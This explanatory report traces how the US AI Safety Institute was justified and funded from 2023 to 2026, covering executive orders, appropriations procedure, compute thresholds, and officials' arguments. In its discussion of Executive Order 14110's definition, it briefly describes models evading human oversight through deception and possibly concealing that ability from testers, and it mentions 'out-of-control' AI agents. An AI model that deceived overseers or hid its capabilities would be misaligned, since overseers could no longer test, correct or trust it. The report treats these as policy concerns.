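# How the US AI Safety Institute Was Justified and Funded, 2023–2026

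## How a federal office gets its mandate and its money

The US AI Safety Institute was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models and help develop safety standards for them. The office still exists, under its third name. Congress has not passed a law establishing it and, through fiscal year 2026, never set aside more than $10 million a year for its work.

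President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. The same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced an institute that would "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust." The institute's $10 million was small for that role, about half of one percent of what NIST received for fiscal 2026. Part of the gap may come from the case officials made for the institute and how members of Congress received it. Part also comes from ordinary federal procedure, under which a president can start an office alone but needs Congress to fund it.

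### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces the legal force of such orders to the president's constitutional powers and to powers that Congress has delegated by statute. A president can therefore tell the commerce secretary to use authority the department already has, and can set deadlines and priorities, but new authority has to come from Congress. Before the president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, circulates a draft among the agencies concerned, and the Justice Department checks its form and legality.

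Richards notes that a later president can generally revoke any earlier order, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry." The institute outlived the order it was based on because the Commerce Department had placed it inside NIST, which kept its own statutory powers.

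An executive order cannot supply money. The Constitution bars anyone from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and the Supreme Court has applied the rule strictly. Executive officials may not use their other powers to force a payment, even indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. A president who wants a new office can ask Congress for the funds or have an agency pay for it with money it already has.

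The second course is also limited, by the Purpose Statute, under which an agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. The Congressional Research Service's short primer *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (2020) covers the rule. An expense is allowed if it is logically related to the appropriation, no law forbids it, and no other appropriation covers it more specifically. NIST has a broad account for scientific and technical research that easily covers testing AI models, and the institute got its first money that way.

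### Authorization and appropriation

Congress deals with federal programs in two steps, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. An *authorization* is a law that establishes or continues an agency or program and defines what it may do. An *appropriation* is a law that provides money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill. For NIST, the House Science Committee handles authorization and the appropriations committees decide the spending.

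An authorization often includes a dollar figure, but an office cannot spend that money until Congress appropriates it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the renamed institute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill alone would not have increased that amount.

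Congress can fund a program it has not authorized. House and Senate rules discourage this, but members can waive the rules. Once such an appropriation becomes law, the agency may in most cases spend all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*. Congress could therefore have given the institute $50 million or $100 million without first passing a law to authorize it. The missing statute could explain the institute's thin funding only politically, if appropriators hesitated to back an office that Congress had not endorsed. That may well be so, but the evidence has to come from what appropriators said or did.

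### Reading a budget figure

Federal fiscal years begin on October 1, but planning starts long before. In the June 2024 slides *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2024), the acting head of the agency's program coordination office, said that planning for fiscal 2026 had already begun, almost 16 months ahead. NIST fits its request to the Commerce Department's priorities and then to the White House's. The House and Senate committees then each amend their own bill. Biden signed the AI order four weeks into fiscal 2024, but the president's request for that year had gone to Congress in the spring, before the institute existed.

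If Congress has not finished its spending bills by October 1, it can pass a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies' funding at the previous year's level and usually bars them from starting new activities. These limits affect a new office more than an established one, because its funding the year before may have been close to zero and a proposed increase has no effect until a regular bill passes.

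An appropriations act gives little detail about how an agency's money is divided. The fiscal 2026 act provided $1,249.2 million for NIST's research account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Most of the breakdown among quantum physics, forensic science, AI and other areas is in an *explanatory statement*, which legislators publish with the bill. Committees also write these statements for their own drafts, as the Senate Appropriations Committee did in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Figures in a committee's version remain proposals until both chambers agree on a final text.

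The exact wording of these statements matters. Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, quoted the joint statement for fiscal 2026, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to the renamed institute. The first phrase sets a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could spend $4 million on the institute and still comply. News reports tend to omit this distinction. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, gave the office's allocation as $10 million per year.

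Officials who exceed a spending ceiling in the appropriations act itself face discipline under the Antideficiency Act and, if they do so willfully, a fine or prison. A ceiling that appears only in an explanatory statement carries no such penalty unless the act adopts it by reference, but agencies nearly always comply because the same committees will write next year's bill. Explanatory statements give figures and purposes far more often than reasons. Congress's reasons for choosing a number usually have to be found in letters, hearings and committee debates, and where those don't give a reason, any explanation is an inference.

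*Reprogramming* means moving money from one use to another within the same account. Szakal's slides show that funding for NIST's research programs fell from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal 2024, and that the agency planned to reprogram up to $10 million of that reduced amount to launch the institute.

### What NIST does

NIST specializes in measurement. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their own results, and keeps official time. Szakal's slides include a request to modernize the building where NIST maintains the radiation standards that every mammogram in the country depends on for accuracy.

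The agency does not regulate AI and cannot license a model, order a company to withdraw one or fine its developer. The institute inherited these limits. The current office's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, so a company can decline testing. In May 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

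NIST was working on AI well before Biden's order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a much larger defense act. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists its provisions, including a new section of federal law on AI standards. In that section, Congress told NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to develop a voluntary framework for managing their risks. Congress told the agency to continue and expand this work in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

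NIST published the resulting AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it groups their tasks under four headings, govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017, last edited September 2026), still lists it. So NIST had a statutory basis for AI measurement and standards when Biden signed the order, but no law established the institute as a separate body with duties and a budget that Congress had agreed to.

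### Three names

The office was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) from November 2023 until June 3, 2025. Lutnick announced that day that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). NIST (2025) confirmed in slides that month that the center would stay within the agency.

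On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By October 12 the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

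| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the Commerce Department announces AISI the same week |
| December 2023 | Leaders of the House Science Committee write to NIST about its plans for AI safety research awards |
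| March 2024 | Congress passes the fiscal 2024 spending law, from which NIST may use up to $10 million for AISI |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 3, 2025 | AISI becomes CAISI |
| January 23, 2026 | Trump signs the fiscal 2026 spending law, with up to $10 million for CAISI |
| June 25, 2026 | The House Science Committee advances a bill to write CAISI into law |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence"; CAISI is CAISSI by October 12 |

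### Three kinds of evidence

People who argue over how much the government should spend on AI safety often talk past each other because they have different kinds of evidence in mind.

*Observed harm* is past damage that someone can document. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to an image of the thief. The case has a police record, and nobody seriously disputes it. It is a weaker argument for the institute than it looks, because the software was a narrow tool and the institute's main task was to test the most advanced general models. Harm from those models would be more direct evidence of the need for the institute. By November 2026 the Associated Press was describing public anxiety over "out-of-control" AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such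 reports count as observed harm only to the extent that someone can show what an agent damaged.

*Measured capability* is a test result showing what a model can do, and it counts as evidence whether or not the model has hurt anyone. One example is a model's score on DualChem. The company Scale AI developed this set of test problems through a partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

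The value of a test result depends on the test. The Associated Press story compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, in which researchers run dummies into walls and publish the data. Crash testers can check their predictions against decades of injuries on real roads, but AI testers have no comparable record, and some of their methods are still in draft. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a guide to evaluating "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

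*Anticipated harm* is damage that nobody has yet seen but that people expect because of trends, expert judgment or argument. One example is the harm described in the warning that future models will let a few people without scientific training make a biological weapon. Critics can fairly object that no one can check this forecast today, but defenders can fairly reply that a government that waited to observe such harm would be waiting for an epidemic.

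Officials often combine measured capability with anticipated harm. A test may show that a model can plan a dangerous synthesis, but however good the test is, any casualty estimate is a forecast that depends on assumptions about who will use the model and what else they would need. In its 2023 announcement, the Commerce Department promised to help researchers "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts," which covers both forecasts and documented damage. CAISI now says on its page that it will focus on "demonstrable risks," such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording suggests a focus on measured capability, since a laboratory can demonstrate what a model can do before anyone has used it to cause damage.

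## The argument made in Executive Order 14110

The case for the institute begins with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), although most of the order concerned other things. The order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. In it, Biden set out eight guiding principles and gave federal agencies deadlines on subjects from visas to veterans' health care. NIST's main AI safety assignments fill less than a page, and the reasons for them are spread across a statement of purpose, the list of principles and a long definition.

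### Harms expected and harms already seen

In section 1, the statement of purpose, Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI "could exacerbate societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation." He also listed lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. He described all of these as possible harms, although fraud and discrimination involving software already existed in 2023.

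Section 2(a), on safety, comes closest to giving a rationale for the institute. In it, Biden called for standardized evaluations of AI systems and for ways to find and reduce their risks "before they are put to use." Tests done before release can measure what a system is capable of, but not the harm it causes in use. Biden listed dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security generally, but gave no example of an AI system that had caused damage in any of these areas.

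In section 2(d), on equity and civil rights, Biden claimed that AI had already caused harm. "We have seen what happens when AI use deepens discrimination and bias," he wrote, naming hiring, housing and health care. He added that irresponsibly deployed systems had caused new types of discrimination and made "online and physical harms" worse. He gave no specific case or citation for these claims.

Section 7 assigns the tasks that follow from that claim to the departments of Justice, Labor, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, and Housing and Urban Development. NIST's safety tasks are in section 4, where Biden again wrote about what AI could do. The separation is not total, because his definition of *red-teaming*, structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws, includes a search for discriminatory outputs. The separation also made administrative sense, since NIST has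 no power to enforce civil rights law. But it meant that an official who defended the institute by pointing to harms that had already happened would have had to cite a part of the order about other agencies.

Biden ordered a record of harm in one field, health care. Section 8(b) gave the health secretary a year to set up a program to identify clinical errors caused by AI and track them in a central repository. Section 4.1 has no equivalent for general AI models, so NIST's assignments under it would not have produced an incident record.

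### The definition of a dangerous model

Much of section 4 depends on the term *dual-use foundation model*, which Biden defined in section 3(k). The first conditions require that the model be trained on broad data, which excludes single-purpose programs such as the face-matching software in the Robert Williams case. It must generally use self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word in a text. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Large language models fit this description and little else does. Anyone with the developer's records can check these conditions without judging whether the model is dangerous.

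Danger enters with the last condition, which is high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. Biden gave three examples:

- The model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
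- It could permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Every item on the list is an ability rather than a harm, and the words "such as by" before the list leave it open to additions. Testers can measure the first ability with an experiment, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. The third is harder to test, because a model that is good at concealment may also conceal that skill.

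The model qualifies if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," such performance. Testers can measure what a model already does, but the definition also covers abilities it does not yet show. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A person who obtains its *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine its output, can retrain it to undo the refusals. Biden raised this problem in section 4.6, on models with publicly available weights, and specified in section 3(k) that safeguards do not take a model out of the definition.

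This is a sensible precaution, since testing only the public version would miss what a determined user could get from the model. It also makes the definition depend on a prediction. Biden did not define "easily," and a day's retraining on a rented computer is very different from months of work by specialists. Two careful testers could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model was covered.

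### The tasks in section 4

Section 4.1(a) gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, or until July 26, 2024, to meet several requirements. NIST had to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, including supplements on generative AI to its Risk Management Framework and its framework for secure software. It also had to start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, with a focus on "capabilities through which AI could cause harm." Finally, it had to write red-teaming guidelines for developers and, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, help make test environments available.

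Executive Order 14110 told NIST to build measuring tools and explain how to use them. It did not tell NIST to test any company's model or decide whether one was fit for release. Section 2(a) calls for evaluations, which gives some support to the institute's later role as a tester, but section 4.1(a) leaves the red-teaming to developers. The nine-month deadline for benchmarks applied only to launching the initiative to create them, which suggests that the drafters did not expect good tests to exist by then.

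Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Department a more direct task, developing its own evaluation tools. At a minimum, these had to detect whether a model could produce outputs that amounted to nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities," meaning abilities that models did not have but might soon acquire. An agency that tests only for current abilities will fall behind if models improve faster than it can write tests. However, the results of testing for extrapolated abilities depend partly on whether a trend continues.

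Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft, and submit its red-teaming results. The red-teaming would follow NIST's guidance once it existed. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 would therefore have made NIST's voluntary guidelines part of a mandatory reporting process.

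### The legal basis for the reports

Biden based this reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president keep industry ready to supply the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handled the reporting, not NIST. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

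The bureau relied on section 705 of the act, which allows the government to collect information for studies of industry's capacity to support national defense. It argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve their products. Because other countries are pursuing the same improvements, it said, American suppliers will need these models to compete. The bureau concluded that the government has to know which companies are building these models and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for military use. It said the government also has to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

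Most of that argument concerns a shortage of good models, whereas section 2(a) of the order concerns the danger from powerful ones. Red-teaming results on biological weapons fit the statute mainly through the argument's last step, about adversaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated the act's coverage of these compelled disclosures as an open question. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, called the AI provision an overreach in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, objected that Biden had relied on the authority of a Cold War-era law to respond to "potential risks." In the bureau's favor, section 705 is a power to gather information, and the proposed rule required only information.

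The bureau never got far enough to settle the point. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as unfinished in a summary based on a November 2024 copy, two months before the order was revoked.

Biden used a different law for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Sections 4.2(c) to (e) directed the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Biden's letter to the House speaker, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tied these provisions to a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The emergency concerned real attacks, but Biden invoked it only for the cloud provisions, so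 it gave no legal support to the reports on models or to NIST's tasks.

### The compute threshold

Before anyone had tested a model, the company training it needed to know whether to report it, so Biden set a threshold based on *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any *cluster*, a group of linked machines in one data center, with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

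Running at full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall short of full speed, and at half speed the job would take about 23 days.

| Training compute | Where the threshold applies | Time on a 10²⁰ cluster at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | General models, Executive Order 14110 | 11.6 days |
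| 10²⁵ operations | General-purpose models, EU AI Act | 28 hours |
| 10²³ operations | Mainly biological data, Executive Order 14110 | 17 minutes |

Morrison Foerster puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second, which implies a cluster of about 50,000 chips. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Excluding that shortcut, as the 2024 proposal did, would put the number of chips nearer 100,000. Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, not counting staff or other computing. Small companies and universities were therefore unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

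Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, linked compute to harm indirectly, through a chain of three correlations. More compute lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and because more people depend on them. All three correlations are loose, and Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

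Training compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it from the training plan, before there is a model to test. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler compared the threshold to the Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and study the risk closely only if it does. The comparison supports the two-step procedure better than the choice of threshold, because scientists can set a contamination level from studies of what a substance does to living things, and no one had comparable data on how much compute makes a model dangerous.

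The main criticism came from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ operations over a higher or lower number. No model then in use met the American threshold, so the policy ignored every system that was already affecting people and rested on a belief that future, larger models would bring new risks. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) similarly argues that people could already use existing models for harm, although all of them fell below the threshold. It lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, less than a quarter of the threshold.

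Hooker also argued that compute was becoming a worse guide to ability. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and further training after the main run can improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball added that a threshold gives companies another reason to use less compute. Hooker preferred a threshold that would change each year with the range of models released, combined with other measures of risk.

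Heim and Koessler accepted much of this but replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a threshold. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then use tests to decide what precautions a company must take. They judged that the order mostly worked this way, because crossing the threshold required a company to report and did not ban its model. They added that a company using less compute to avoid the rule, with the same methods, would end up with a weaker model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as most useful for initial screening.

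The comparison between Aya and BLOOM shows that a newer small model can beat an older large one, but this does not quite answer the defenders, because the order focused on where new dangers would appear first. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes this point, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

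Hooker's objection to the 10²⁶ threshold is stronger. Heim and Koessler wrote that a regulator should choose that number only if it believes that no current model has worrying abilities. So both sides agreed that the threshold was a precaution about future models, but they disagreed on whether it was a good use of a government's limited staff.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, leading models would go from GPT-4's estimated compute to above the threshold in about 13 months. Biden anticipated this and told the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly. The 2024 proposal raised the minimum network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but kept the threshold for models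 at 10²⁶. The bureau estimated at the time that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### The evidence behind the order

Biden cited no study, test result or incident in support of NIST's tasks. The documents he named in section 2(d), including NIST's own Risk Management Framework, are policies and guides. In section 4.4, he gave the homeland security secretary 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to report on which types of models posed the risk. He gave the defense secretary 120 days to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. Biden thus made help with such weapons part of a legal definition before he had the results of these studies.

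In their own accounts, officials discuss compute more than harm. Ben Buchanan was a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, and CSIS (2024), a Washington research center, introduced him as the leader of many of the administration's AI initiatives. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from after he left government, covers scaling laws, computing power and the small White House team that moved early on export controls. Someone who trusts scaling laws can expect much more capable models within a few years without having seen any harm from present ones. That reasoning is documented for the chip export controls. It probably lay behind the order's threshold too, but this is an inference and would not explain the choice of 10²⁶.

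The Bureau of Industry and Security cited seven sources in the footnotes to its proposed rule. Six are company web pages about AI in products such as drones, sensors and security software. The seventh is a count of large AI models by researchers at Epoch AI, which the bureau used to show that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." These are reasonable sources for a claim about the defense industry, but none documents harm from a model.

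The order's argument is stronger if it is read as being about ignorance. Biden referred in section 2(a) to AI's "opacity and complexity," and a government that cannot tell what a new technology can do has good reason to ask its measurement agency to find out, even if there is no record of harm. But this argument gives Congress no way to judge whether finding out is worth $10 million or $100 million, and Biden offered no estimate. The only dollar figure in the order's 36 pages is up to $2 million in prize money for programs that help small businesses.

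### Whether the order created the institute

Executive Order 14110 did not create or name the institute. The nearest reference is in section 2(a), where Biden wrote that safe AI would require "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to deal with risks.

Biden explicitly called for several new bodies in the order, but not for the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department established. Section 12 established the White House AI Council, with 28 named officials besides its chair. Section 4.3 directed the homeland security secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee that is easy to confuse with the institute. Other sections provided for a health department task force on AI, a task force on hiring, and at least four new National AI Research Institutes under the National Science Foundation.

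The mandate the order gave NIST was fragile. Section 13(b) made the whole order subject to available appropriations, and section 13(c) ruled out any right enforceable in court, so nobody could sue if NIST missed a deadline. NIST's main assignments were also one-time deliverables. Once the 270 days had passed, an official asking Congress for another year's money could still cite the general principle in section 2(a), but not a list of unfinished tasks with dates.

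Trump could revoke Executive Order 14110 without a vote in Congress, and he did so on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (CounselStack). A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, directed White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The review covered NIST's work under section 4.1, whichever office had done it. The institute survived inside NIST, but no statute required the new administration to keep it open.

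## The Commerce Department's public case for the institute

Executive Order 14110 did not mention an institute, so officials had to explain separately why the country needed one. They did this mostly in speeches and press releases between November 2023 and May 2024. They cited harms that AI had already caused or was expected to cause. They also argued that the country needed a common way to measure AI, that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust, and that the United States should lead. They gave little evidence for any of this until the institute published its first test results in November 2024.

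### Three announcements in one day

The Biden administration announced the institute three times on November 1, 2023. The Commerce Department issued a press release, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park.

The Department of Commerce said in the press release that the institute would help develop safety and testing standards, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places to test AI systems. The department mentioned "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" but gave no example of either. Raimondo's statement was about American leadership and NIST's long history of developing standards.

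Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, talked much more about harm. She began with forecasts of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions. She then described threats she said were "currently causing harm." Her examples were a senior who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from AI-generated fiction. She wanted the term "AI safety" to cover all these dangers.

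Harris gave no names, dates or numbers, although real cases existed. Her example of the young father, for instance, closely resembles the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The facial recognition used in that case and the insurance algorithms she mentioned both fell outside the institute's main subject. Her examples of faked images and disinformation were closer to its work, because it was supposed to help people identify AI-generated content.

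Harris also argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of public safety. This argument supports regulation, which the institute could not impose, and she also called on Congress to pass laws. In the same speech she announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination, but she gave no figure for the institute. The White House, in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), called the measures she announced on the trip a demonstration of American leadership on AI.

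In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, delivered at Bletchley Park, Raimondo (2023) discussed only the most advanced systems. She said they were dangerous because they could be misused or might not work as intended, and that the institute would provide places to test "both known risks and emerging risks at the frontier." The press release used "known impacts" instead of "known risks." The difference may have been accidental, but "impacts" covers only what has already happened, which excludes known risks that have never hurt anyone.

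Raimondo compared the task to the nuclear age, when rival superpowers agreed on ways to reassure each other. The comparison is a good argument for international cooperation but less useful as evidence of danger, because governments negotiated nuclear safeguards after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when everyone had seen what the weapons could do. Raimondo also asked companies for help, saying, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," as Rappler reported.

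### Measurement, trust and leadership

Over the next few months, officials talked less about particular harms and more about measurement. In prepared remarks for a workshop on November 17, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the administration would combine voluntary commitments with standards and testing (NIST, 2023). She called the goal "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI."

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order, as the institute's director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. In the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Raimondo again spoke of leading the world. Tabassi said the country needed "a firm understanding of the technology," including what it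 could and could not do. Kelly said her first priority was to carry out the order's tasks, most of which were due by July, but that she also wanted to make the institute a long-term asset.

On February 8, Raimondo announced a consortium to support the institute, with more than 200 members that included AI companies, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. In the US Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, she linked its work to "America's competitive edge." The department called the consortium the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled. Its size shows that many organizations were interested in AI testing, but is little evidence of how dangerous AI was. The department's announcement mentioned none of the fears about generative AI that The Star listed in *US says leading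 AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* (2024), which included lost jobs, disrupted elections and systems that could overpower humans.

Locascio gave a broader reason that day, one that doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt. In a statement published by NIST (2024), she said that, as with every new technology, "we need to know how to measure its capabilities, its limitations, its impacts."

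In May 2024 Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision, a short statement of its goals. In the Commerce Department's accompanying press release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she warned of "very real dangers" if companies do not develop and deploy AI responsibly. The release sums up the vision in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It also lists the problems the institute would work on, including the lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models, weak testing methods and poor coordination between countries.

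That list of problems was the easiest part of the case to check, because the problems were gaps in the available tools. Confirming that developers lacked an agreed test did not require a record of injuries. AI safety was also new to most policymakers. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024), published that June, dates its rise as a leading policy concern to "recent months."

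Raimondo also said in May that safety fosters innovation. Kelly explained the idea more fully in July in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington research center. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she said. Her host, Gregory Allen, added that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of catching fire.

Kelly offered no data for the link between safety and adoption, and the interview contains some evidence against it. Allen described an outstanding programmer who had found AI of little use a year earlier but now worked with it all day, without waiting for any government test. The electric car comparison better supports the case for measurement, since buyers can avoid a car with a 10 percent fire risk only if someone has measured that risk.

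Raimondo was more willing than Kelly to admit a conflict between safety and speed. TIME reported that in November 2024 she told a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco that advancing AI was right, but advancing it as quickly as possible "without thinking of the consequences" was not smart.

### Testing before there is proof

The best argument for the institute is spread across these statements, and no official set it out in one place. In 2023 the government did not know whether advanced models could seriously help someone attack a computer network or grow a dangerous pathogen. If it guessed wrong, it could leave the public exposed or restrict a useful technology for no reason. Testing would reduce the need to guess, but good tests take time to build, so the work had to start before anyone had proof of harm. On this view, the thin evidence in the November 2023 speeches was a reason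 to fund the institute, because its job was to produce better evidence.

Public funding for some of this work also makes sense. Every developer can use a common benchmark, even those that contributed nothing to it, so each has a reason to let others pay. A developer also has little reason to publish a test that its own model fails.

Allen asked Kelly why the government needed its own experts, given that companies already wanted their products to be safe. She first cited the speed of progress since the launch of ChatGPT and models' rising scores on scientific benchmarks. She also said that federal agencies had knowledge companies lacked, such as the defense and intelligence agencies' expertise in cyberattacks. Finally, she said that laboratories and nonprofits were producing competing standards, and someone had to set a "gold standard."

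Kelly's second reason is the most convincing, because a company cannot acquire the government's knowledge of foreign weapons programs by hiring people. The third is weaker, since industry groups often agree on standards without a federal office.

A skeptic can object that this reasoning would justify almost any new office. Every technology has unknown effects, as Locascio conceded in his comparison with "every new technology", and the government does not set up an institute for each one. The reasoning also gives no point at which the work should stop, since finding a danger would justify the office and finding none would not rule out that the next model might be dangerous. Raimondo, Harris and Kelly did not say in their public statements what results would show that the country did not need the institute.

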